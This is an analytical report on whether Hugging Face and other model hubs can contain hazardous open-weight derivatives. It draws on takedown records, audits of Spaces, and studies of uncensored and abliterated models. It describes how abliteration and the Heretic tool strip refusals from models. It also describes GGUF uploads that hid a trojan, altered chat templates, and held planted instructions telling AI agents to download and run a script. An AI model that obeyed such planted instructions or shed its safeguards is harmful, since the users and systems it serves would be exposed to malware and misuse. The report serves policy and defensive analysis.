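# Can model hubs like Hugging Face contain hazardous open-weight derivatives?

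## What does it mean to say that hubs can contain harmful models?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model, while others publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. "Open source" usually also covers things like the training code, which most developers of open-weight models don't release. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine without the developer's permission or knowledge.

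People also change the files. Any modified version is a derivative, and the model it comes from is its base model. A fine-tune is a derivative made by training the base model further on chosen data. Other derivatives merge several models into one, or compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Most of this is ordinary engineering. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking as typical reasons to adapt a model.

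A model hub is a website where users upload, find and download models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) defines hubs by whether outsiders can upload their own models, which excludes Midjourney, an image generator whose customers can use its models but not add to them. Hugging Face, a company based in the United States and France, runs the largest hub. It held about 300,000 models in August 2023. By September 2026, it had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced that it would buy the company for $12.93 billion, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*. Smaller hubs include Civitai, which specialises in image models, and GitHub, a software site that also hosts models.

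A hub stores model files, gives each model a page with documentation, ranks models and makes them searchable, and sometimes lets visitors run a model on the hub's own servers. Its control over a model depends heavily on which of these services people use. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024), in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a guide from the non-profit Partnership on AI, point out that a hub can monitor how people use a model on its servers and can cut them off. The hub can do neither once a user has downloaded the model. For models that people download, the hub can control only the download itself, through gating, which makes users accept terms or get approval first, and takedown, which removes the model or disables its download.

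### Three kinds of hazardous derivative

Some derivatives have lost their safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or a weapon, and an uncensored model is a derivative that no longer refuses them. ("Abliterated" models, a common label on Hugging Face, are one variety.) *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of text models fine-tuned for this purpose in the thousands. The change need not add anything to what the model knows. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, calls the result an "evil twin" that is just as capable as the original but has no ethical or legal bounds. The danger of an uncensored model therefore depends mostly on its base model, since removing the refusals from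 a weak model leaves it weak.

Other derivatives have gained a dangerous capability that the base model lacked or had only in a crude form. Casper and colleagues cite variants tuned for specific malicious tasks. The most serious established case involves image models. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that preceded its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. GPT-4chan roughly fits this category too. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher made it in 2022 by fine-tuning an open model, GPT-J, on more than 130 million posts from a message board notorious for far-right hate, and Hugging Face eventually blocked it. The hazard in such derivatives comes from the extra training, so the training data matters as much as the model. In comments to a US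 government inquiry, Hugging Face (2024) accordingly described limiting access to harmful datasets as a further layer of protection.

The remaining kind of harmful model targets a specific person. An image model fine-tuned on photographs of a named individual can depict them in scenes that never happened, and a voice model can make them appear to say things they never said. Neither requires frontier capability. Hugging Face told the inquiry that non-consensual intimate imagery was the most serious and pressing risk from new models, and that the most worrying models were well below the size threshold in proposed rules for "dual-use" models. A model made to produce sexual images of a particular woman can injure her again with each new person who uses it, whereas an uncensored text model might do no damage when used by a million people and a great deal when used by one.

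### The worry, the reply and the counter

Murphy and colleagues worry that once developers release open-weight models, "they cannot be recalled, and access cannot be effectively restricted." Hardly anyone disputes that recall is impossible. Partnership on AI (2024) called the release of weights irreversible, and Bengio and colleagues use the same word in the 2026 report. People disagree about whether anyone can restrict access afterwards, and the question about hubs is part of that disagreement.

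Much of the argument took shape in spring 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on models with widely available weights. Its questions included whether there was any way to regain control of weights already in circulation and what part hosting services should play. Hugging Face answered that, with good governance, platforms can add warnings, steer users to safer models, and gate or remove a model, "drastically reducing availability as a risk mitigation strategy." It compared models built specifically to do harm to malware, saying that there is no trade-off to weigh and that the hub's content policy applies.

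GitHub (2024) wrote that wide availability is "a function of discovery, governed by online platforms." A file posted somewhere on the internet is obscure by default, and it becomes widely available only when people can find it, which mostly happens on a few large sites. Gorwa and Veale, academics who do not run a hub, reached a compatible view when considering regulation. They described Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy and asked how hubs might serve as a fair and proportionate point of access for regulators.

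The counterargument is that copies of a model can spread outside the hub. The NTIA (2024) acknowledged this even though it closed its inquiry in July of that year by recommending that the government monitor open-weight models without mandating restrictions on them. It noted that a platform such as Hugging Face can remove weights, but users who have already downloaded them can share them by other means. The French company Mistral had published its Mixtral 8x7B model as a torrent, a file that users' computers pass directly to one another with no central host. Hugging Face said in its own comments that, for models that spread by torrent, updates and removals will often depend on other channels and on action wherever people use the model.

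These parties see both uses and limits in what hubs can do. Casper and colleagues, who include a Hugging Face researcher, write that withdrawing a model can make it much less accessible, but that nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing existing copies. Bengio and colleagues call removal "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users" but add that motivated actors can still find a copy. GitHub argued that platforms govern availability, but also warned against "security through obscurity" as an answer to malicious use. These positions are in tension, because a takedown works largely by making a model obscure. The most charitable reading is that GitHub wanted policymakers to treat availability as a matter of degree and not to rely on takedowns for the worst cases.

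Motives also differ. Hugging Face and GitHub both run hubs, and GitHub told the NTIA that the evidence did not justify government restrictions on open release. That case is easier to make if hubs can manage harmful derivatives. But opponents of regulation can equally argue from the fact that copies spread beyond a hub's control. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared open models with encryption and called restrictions on them "ultimately ineffective at addressing risk." Safety researchers start from the same fact and conclude that developers should be more careful about what they release.

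### Four premises behind the reply

The claim that hubs can contain hazardous derivatives needs four things to be true:

1. Most people who get derivatives get them through hubs.
2. Hubs can recognise the hazardous ones.
3. Hubs act on them in time.
4. What hubs remove does not stay as easy to get, or to remake, as it was before.

The best-supported premise is that hubs are the main route to models. Hugging Face operates at a large scale, and Casper and colleagues give over 3 million downloads a month from it for gpt-oss-120b alone. In a book that Gorwa and Veale quote, Hugging Face's own researchers recall that before hubs existed, people posted models "just anywhere" and the right one was hard to find. This evidence doesn't measure how many people get models elsewhere, though, and Casper and colleagues stress how hard it is to track where open models go. Even if most users rely on hubs,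 the few who intend serious harm may not, because they have more reason than others to look beyond a moderated site.

Recognising a harmful model is harder. Gorwa and Veale explain that a model, unlike a post or a video, can hold content that nobody sees until the right prompt brings it out, and that it is a tool, whose harm depends on what its user does with it. A moderator who opens the file sees only numbers. Hugging Face told the NTIA that it had based past decisions on the type of model, its design process, the choice of training data and the documentation as well as on test results, because tests alone can miss the context. Much of that information comes from the uploader. A model advertised as uncensored is easy to find, but the hub must still decide whether a model that refuses nothing is hazardous or merely a research artefact, and whether the answer depends on how powerful the base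 model is. A model that bears a real person's name and face is easier to judge once the hub knows that the person has not consented.

A hub can review models before publication or respond to complaints afterwards, and Srikumar and colleagues consider both. Advance review would catch a model before anyone copies it, but it fits badly with developers' frequent small revisions and might turn the hub from a neutral platform into a publisher. Responding to complaints takes fewer resources but happens later. In the case of GPT-4chan, the chief executive of Hugging Face first stepped in three days after the upload. Until then, anyone could download the model with one click. Whether three days is "in time" depends on how many people wanted the model and whether any of them meant to pass it on.

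The last premise covers two routes, either of which can fail without the other. A user turned away by a takedown might find a mirror, meaning a copy at another account, site or network. Or the user might go back to the base model, which is usually still on the hub, and make the derivative again. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work onerous. This argument applies most directly to uncensored models. If one is easy to remake, removing it achieves little even when every copy disappears. A derivative that depends on rare data or long training is harder to replace, because the next person would have to find similar data or repeat the training.

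All four conditions have to hold together, which is more demanding than it sounds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the people who want hazardous derivatives look for them on hubs; that 80% of those people want a model the hub would recognise as hazardous; that 70% of these arrive after the takedown; and that 80% of the people whom the takedown stops neither find a copy nor make one. The share that moderation keeps from getting a model is

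0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.40.

Each figure looks respectable, but 60% of people still get the harmful model they wanted. Whether stopping the other 40% counts as a success depends on the harm at issue and on who gets through, and the people most determined to do damage are more likely than average to get through.

### Three meanings of "contain"

"Contain" can mean making a model unobtainable, reducing how many people get it, or delaying its spread, and evidence against one of these may not count against the others. So FAR.AI's statement that nobody can effectively restrict access may be compatible with Hugging Face's statement that removal drastically reduces availability, even though the two appear to contradict each other.

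A model becomes unobtainable only if every premise holds without exception. If even one person has a copy on a private disk and is willing to share it, the attempt fails. None of the hub defenders here claims that hubs can make a model unobtainable, and Bengio and colleagues rule it out, saying there is no way to roll back all existing copies. But this is the standard that matters if the fear is that a derivative could help one competent person cause mass casualties. A hub that turned away 99 in 100 would-be users might still not have prevented that harm.

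Most defenders have the more modest aim of reducing the number of people who get a model. Srikumar and colleagues say that hubs should enforce their terms to "reduce discovery and use of concerning models." Enforcement does this by adding friction, the extra time, skill or money a person needs to get a model once the easiest source is gone. Partnership on AI explicitly defended friction in its comments to the NTIA. It argued that synthetic media safeguards that rely on well-behaved companies are worth having because they slow the spread of harmful material, even though they do not stop everyone. This argument applies well to models that target a person, because fewer users means fewer images and less harassment, but it supports restricting uncensored models only to the extent that the people who give up would have done harm.

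Containing a model can also mean delaying its spread, even though everyone who wants it may eventually get it. Delay is useful mainly when others use the time to act. A victim can get a model taken down before classmates or colleagues hear of it, and a software company can fix a flaw before a derivative that exploits it becomes common. Hubs can't control how long the delay remains useful, because developers keep releasing stronger base models. A derivative that is scarce and dangerous one year may be easy to match the next year using an ordinary downloaded model.

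## What can a hub do, and what has Hugging Face done?

Hugging Face's content policy sets out which uploads the company may remove. The version in force in October 2026 is dated 10 April 2025, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms. The policy bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal, and it lets the company disable content and close accounts. It also requires a real adult's explicit consent for sexual content about them. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) had adopted consent as a "core value". The clause on hacking, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

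How much the clause covers depends on the word "designed". It plainly covers a model whose page offers it for breaking into computers, but it may not cover one that has merely stopped refusing requests, since its maker can say they built it for research or ordinary security work. The policy also allows Hugging Face to moderate uploads case by case as new risks emerge, even outside the listed categories. ConductAtlas points out that this case-by-case provision gives no criteria, process or notice requirements. Hugging Face can therefore remove almost any model, but nobody can tell from the policy when it will.

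### Gates, reports and scans

Uploaders, rather than the hub, control gating on Hugging Face. According to *Gated models*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation, a new model has no gate unless its author turns one on. Users must then log in and agree to share their username and email address with the author. By default, the site approves them automatically and they can download the files immediately. To choose among applicants, the author must select manual approval, as Meta in effect did for Llama 2 by taking requests on its own website. The author can also ask applicants for their company, country and intended use, and can later block anyone from further downloads.

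An automatic gate therefore gives the author a list of names and turns away only people who won't give an email address. Manual approval can do more, but only if the author wants to keep some people out. A company releasing a sensitive research model may well want that, but access to an uncensored model is up to the person who uncensored it in order to share it, and they probably don't want to restrict it.

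Anyone can report a model. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the person reporting it picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description, which opens a public discussion on the model's page. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead. The public format fits the company's stated preference for letting authors and users settle problems themselves, with staff "intervening only when necessary." That might work well for a mislabelled dataset, but it is a poor fit for a woman who finds a model trained on her face, because she would have to complain publicly on the page she wants removed, where the model's maker can read her complaint.

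Hugging Face scans files automatically, without waiting for a complaint. Its *Malware Scanning* page describes an antivirus program that checks every file each time an uploader saves a change. If the program flags a file, the site warns visitors and advises the owner to delete it. Outside security firms add their own scanners, partly because some older model formats can run code on a user's computer as soon as the user loads the file. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about the security firm JFrog, explains that code inside a model file is often harmless, so JFrog's software analyses what the code does instead of flagging all of it.

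### Why malware is easier to find than a dangerous capability

In late November 2026, a researcher reported scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and finding five malicious ones (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). All five used GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers. A GGUF file starts with a header that gives the location of the weights, and software ignores any bytes after the weights. An account called Mir2k had used that space to hide a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control, in two uncensored models. On 26 November it also changed the models' chat templates, the small programs that format each conversation, so that replies began with a command that would unpack the trojan if the user ran it. The other three models, from a second account, contained hidden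 instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November, when all were still online. Hugging Face had disabled them all by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). An identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models, where it had 173 downloads.

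It is encouraging that an outsider could check the entire site and that the company acted within days. But Hugging Face's own scanner, which runs at every change, had not kept these files off the site. Düzgün explains that antivirus engines don't detect the trojan in its compressed form. The count of five also covers only the kinds of attack Düzgün looked for. Six months earlier, the security firm HiddenLayer had found a password-stealing program in a fake copy of an OpenAI release. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake was among the site's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it.

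Even so, malware is easier to detect than a harmful capability. Malware is a distinct part of the file, so a scanner can look for it with a simple rule, such as treating any bytes after the weights as suspect. Once someone has identified a bad file, software can recognise exact copies by their digital fingerprint. A model's ability to write an exploit or undress someone in a photograph is spread across billions of weights that it also uses for harmless tasks, and any small change to those weights gives the file a new fingerprint. Moderators therefore have to rely on the model's label, its lineage or its behaviour.

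A hub can find many of these models by their labels, because uploaders want people to find their work. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a tool for removing refusals). *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) used only metadata from Hugging Face and Civitai to identify almost 35,000 model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. A hub could already run the same searches. If it then removed what it found, uploaders would start to use blander names, and the searches would work less well. The removals would still help somewhat, because models with bland names are also harder for would-be users to find.

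A moderator can use a derivative's lineage to estimate how capable it could be, and could also use it to narrow the search for hazardous models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites earlier research that traced 212 cases of malicious AI services to eight underlying language models. The criminals may not have gotten all eight from hubs, but if abuse is this concentrated, a hub could monitor the descendants of a few strong models instead of its whole library.

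Uploaders usually name the base model, but they can lie or leave it out. Comparing weights offers a partial check. Abliteration, the standard edit for removing refusals, builds on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal calculations can determine whether it refuses a request. The edit removes one direction from those calculations. In principle, someone with both the original and the edited model can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for the simple pattern this leaves. Compression would blur the pattern, and further training on harmful data would leave a messier one. The comparison would show only that someone had removed the refusals, which most uploaders of such models already announce.

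The remaining option is to run the model. A tester can send it harmful requests and count the refusals, or set it a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds. Stokel-Walker cites tests of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 by the AI company Anthropic. The model exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in separate tests it complied with every harmful request after the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. Such tests measure the hazard directly, but they take too much computing time for any hub to run a full set on three million models. A hub could run them on the popular descendants of strong base models.

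### The record on downloadable models

Hugging Face improvised its early decisions. After its chief executive stepped in over GPT-4chan in 2022, the company first switched off the widget that let visitors run the model in their browsers, but left the files up. It disabled downloads later. Switching off the widget affected casual visitors but didn't stop people from downloading their own copy, which would let them run a bot.

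Hugging Face then handled two similar sets of voice models differently. It removed several that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. A co-founder took one down personally, saying that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* revealed that the site still hosted models that did essentially the same with Joe Biden's voice. The article appeared a few weeks after the company had confirmed that China was blocking its site. A rule about consent should protect both men equally, and 404 Media asked whether the company was enforcing its rules selectively. It may have been, but the same pattern would appear if the company mostly responds to complaints and people complained only about the Xi models.

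Sexual deepfakes should be simpler to handle, since the policy forbids them outright. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models built to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models the reporters flagged. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found tools on the site for making fake nude images of that official, sitting members of Congress and a top judge. Difficulty recognizing the models can't explain why they were on the site, since reporters found them from outside the company and many had explicit filenames.

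In early October 2026, Hugging Face also took down one model advertised for hacking but left similar ones up. The removed model was a version of GLM-5.3 labelled in its name as abliterated "for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, as well as an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, a strong Chinese open-weight model. The remaining GLM-5.3 derivative was gated, with a request that users accept conditions, and its maker reported that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders also advertised models for offensive hacking. One described its GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said that in tests it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

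Hugging Face probably acts on the cases someone brings to its attention and doesn't look for similar ones. The October takedown could also be read as a narrow application of the "designed to" clause, in which the first model was removed for its advertised purpose and its sibling stayed up because its description was vaguer. That rule would be defensible but weak, because an uploader could comply by editing the title, and it doesn't explain why other models that advertise the same purpose stayed up. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the Heretic tool, would object to a broader sweep. He says that removing refusals simply turns a model into "an answering machine." His objection is somewhat persuasive for general-purpose uncensored models, but much less so for a model whose maker advertises it for ransomware.

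### Spaces, where the hub keeps control

Hugging Face loses control of a model once someone downloads it, but it keeps control of Spaces, which are small apps that users build and the company runs on its own servers. Visitors type a request or upload a picture in their browser, without installing anything. Hugging Face can shut a Space down at any time, so hub moderation should be more likely to work on Spaces than anywhere else.

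*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026) is an audit of Hugging Face Spaces carried out for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign of checking their outputs, and none checked the requests or pictures users submitted. The researchers then gave the models behind the nine most prominent image-editing Spaces the same plain instruction to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did so.

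To find out what people ask for, they set up image-editing Spaces, recorded the requests for a week and returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 distinct submissions, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all submissions, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the picture. Women were the target in 95% of the requests to sexualise someone. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) involved a minor. Only 3.6% of requests concerned someone recognisable, so a filter for famous faces would miss nearly everyone affected.

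Some of these numbers are uncertain. One language model judged the code and another classified the requests, and people checked a subset of the request classifications. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they never advertised their Spaces as sexual. But the constant error messages may have raised the figure, since a frustrated user could try several wordings and each would count separately. The researchers also can't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even if the share of popular Spaces with a safeguard in their code were several times the reported 3%, most would still have none.

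Hugging Face had seen the findings before publication. Two days after the report came out, Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company and summarised its reported response. The company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards adopted by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem, but also said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what the company had tried, how many tools it had removed and how a person shown in such an image could notify it.

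The technical claim is partly right. Each Space runs code its author wrote, so a single filter would have to understand a million or more differently built apps. But the hub doesn't need to read every request if it can find out which apps are dangerous. On 5 August, AI Forensics updated its project page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) to announce a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The prototype found Spaces on Hugging Face that could. The hub could require those apps to add a filter or close. Some developers already use one that comes with Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and blocks explicit pictures before the user sees them.

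### Legal duties and a new owner

US law requires more of a host when a harmful upload is an image than when it is a model. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Victims can use it to have individual images removed, but not the model that produced them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most civil claims over what their users upload.

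Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts must give people a way to report illegal content, and they risk losing their protection from liability if they know about such content and don't act promptly. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor uploads. The UK's Online Safety Act goes further by requiring services to assess the risk of illegal content in advance, and it also requires them to remove such content swiftly once they know of it. Both laws have definitions broad enough to include a model file, but they mostly matter for model files when another law makes the file itself illegal to possess or share. Few laws do that. British ministers proposed one in 2025, in a bill that would make it an offence to possess or supply AI models made to produce child abuse images.

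On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament also approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate images or that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban will start on 2 December 2026 if the Council of the EU formally adopts it. They say it targets the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them to make such images, so it is unclear how it would apply to a host. A Space that undresses people looks much more like a "system" than a file of weights does. In *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, Stan (2026) relays the criticism that a ban aimed at apps will miss the tools upstream of them.

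Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face. When it announced its agreement to buy the company, it promised that the hub would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and go on supporting open-weight models "from every model builder." The promise is mainly about competition, with developers free to choose their models, cloud providers and chips. It doesn't commit Nvidia to hosting every derivative. Nvidia also said that it could help improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, and it has the computing power to test models on a scale that might be expensive for Hugging Face. But Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models to the site, and it has a commercial interest in people running them.

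Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not complete. In October 2026 the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

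## Do gated and removed models get out anyway?

Meta's models are the longest-running test of whether a developer can limit who gets its weights. In February 2023, the company offered LLaMA, a family of four text models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, a 4chan user posted a torrent link to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and that someone used Meta's GitHub page to ask the company to add a torrent link there.

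Meta wanted the approval process to let outsiders study the model without releasing it to the general public. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the result was the worst of both worlds because the model was still fairly closed to ordinary people but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out." Ordinary people soon had it too, and in a letter to Meta that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) noted that people were using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder.

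Meta tried to get copies taken down. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a repository called llama-dl, which it accused of hosting the model or helping people download it. Meta alleged that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. One complaint can evidently cover many copies on a platform that tracks who copied what. But the notice came more than two weeks after the leak, and GitHub had no power over the torrents. In June, the two senators still wrote of the model's "unrestrained availability."

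### Meta's gates since LLaMA

With later Llama models, Meta stopped trying to keep the weights scarce. On its *Llama-3.1-405B* page (2024) on Hugging Face, Meta asks users to share their contact information and accept a licence. Meta (2024) reported in a letter to the US Copyright Office that people had downloaded the previous version, Llama 3, more than 1.2 million times within a week of its release and had shared over 600 derivatives on Hugging Face.

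The form records who has accepted Meta's terms, but it applies only to Meta's own page. If someone re-uploads the files without a gate, anyone else can download them without filling in the form.

Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked about a day before Meta officially released it on 23 July 2024. The GenAI360 newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* traced the leak to Hugging Face and said that a download then appeared on 4chan. According to NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM*, the Hugging Face repository soon vanished, and its owner had apparently failed to make it private in time. This leak is weak evidence about containment, because Meta published the model itself the next day, so nobody needed to keep the leaked copy available. But quick removal from the hub didn't stop the files, which came to about 764 gigabytes, from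 appearing elsewhere.

Meta's practice on releasing weights has varied by model in 2026. In April it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, described this as a turn away from the Llama strategy. On 10 August Meta released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and pass on the model (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an essay quoted in Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) that American open models should be the best in the world.

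Meta then released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, in October. Mixpeek's *Muse Spark*, a software vendor's guide, says that this version is gated on Hugging Face under Meta's own licence, while the weights of the model that Meta sells access to remain closed. Removing Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face alone would not make it unavailable, since Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names three other places to download it, run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Third parties have also published copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a compressed version on Hugging Face. Meta presumably welcomes such copies, since it lists Unsloth's software among the tools that run the model.

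Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights are open, and tested the model against the company's own thresholds before release. The gate is therefore a minor safeguard at most. The main safeguard is the safety training, which makers of uncensored models try to undo.

A restrictive licence gives Meta grounds to complain about derivatives. The project behind Heretic, the tool for removing refusals, took down all its Llama derivatives after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* adds that the exact legal claims are not fully public. The removals covered only that project's repositories, so Meta would have to pursue other accounts separately. Meta would also have little basis for a similar notice about an uncensored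 Muse Glimmer, because its Apache 2.0 licence permits modification.

Developers can withdraw something more effectively when they run it themselves. Blumenthal and Hawley mention Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down shortly after release because it gave wrong and troubling answers. Closing the chatbot cut off its users, as shutting down a Space does.

### Who copies uncensored models

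The most detailed count of uncensored models and their copies comes from Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study by the AI security company 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates and reject about 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360 repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026. These included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, and the rest were merges and datasets. Based on the study's percentages, roughly three in ten of the repositories descended from Llama.

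Most of the copies come from redistributors, accounts that repackage other people's models, usually by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. Garcia and colleagues found at least 1,055 accounts that produced uncensored models and at least 1,011 that redistributed them. Only 24% of the producers did both. The redistributors don't seem to coordinate with the producers. They take whatever is public, and some convert models on request.

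Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but they were unevenly distributed. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while other producers' models averaged fewer than two. Some originals may have no copies.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that taking down originals "does not meaningfully reduce availability." Their main example is Triangle104, an account that had published 936 of the compressed copies. The account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They say that copies persist elsewhere but don't report checking this, and they don't say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. The claim is plausible for popular models. One model commissioned by Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models, had 73 repackaged versions from several accounts, including Triangle104, so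 losing one account would hardly have mattered. For less popular models, someone would need to search for remaining copies to test the claim.

All 8,164 of these copies were on Hugging Face. If an original were taken down, its copies would remain only if the company left them up. The company could probably find many of them, since the researchers used public information to trace copies to their sources. GitHub did something comparable in 2023, when it applied one takedown notice to 403 repositories. A hub can't remove copies on other sites or private machines, and the study didn't count any of those directly.

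Copying is also concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies and the largest alone making 36%. One of the other two describes itself as part of the largest account's team, and the third, Triangle104, is already gone. Garcia and colleagues call redistribution the narrowest point in the system. They say acting against redistributors would affect more of the supply than acting against producers, 61% of whom had published just one uncensored model.

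Closing all three accounts would still have left almost 4,000 copies, more than one per original on average. Other people could also take over the work, since much of it is automated. Closing the accounts would remove many other models as well. One account had published more than 26,000 models, of which the researchers counted only 364 as uncensored copies. Hugging Face could avoid most of that loss by leaving the accounts open and removing only the uncensored copies, but it would then have to keep checking for new ones.

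Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. Heretic uncensors a model with a single command, a job that used to require some knowledge of the model's internals. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, but the rest, roughly 155 a month, were still well above the old rate. Some of these may also have been made with Heretic, because 21% of all the originals had no indication of how they were produced.

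Some of the increase may come from how the researchers counted. They could only find models still on the site when they searched, and older models had had more time to disappear. For the same reason, the study can't show how often takedowns succeed. If Hugging Face had removed a model and every copy of it in 2024, that model would be missing from the data.

The classification is also uncertain. The researchers relied on a single pass by a language model and had no one check a sample by hand, so they don't know how many repositories it mislabelled. They left out Chinese hubs such as ModelScope, private repositories and direct downloads, which probably makes the total too low. These omissions matter most for the people moderation is least likely to reach.

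### Where applications get their models

Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub to see what people do with uncensored models, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend one. In 43% of them, the introductory page mentioned Ollama, a program for running models locally that has its own online library. Only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models accounted for 30% of the applications. The researchers attribute this mainly to Dolphin being in Ollama's library, which lets a developer add it with one command.

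The timing fits that explanation. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the increase sped up before Heretic existed. But applications built on ordinary local models may have multiplied over the same period, and the study doesn't include them for comparison. A mention of Ollama on a project's introductory page also doesn't prove that anyone runs the application. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, an average of around seven each.

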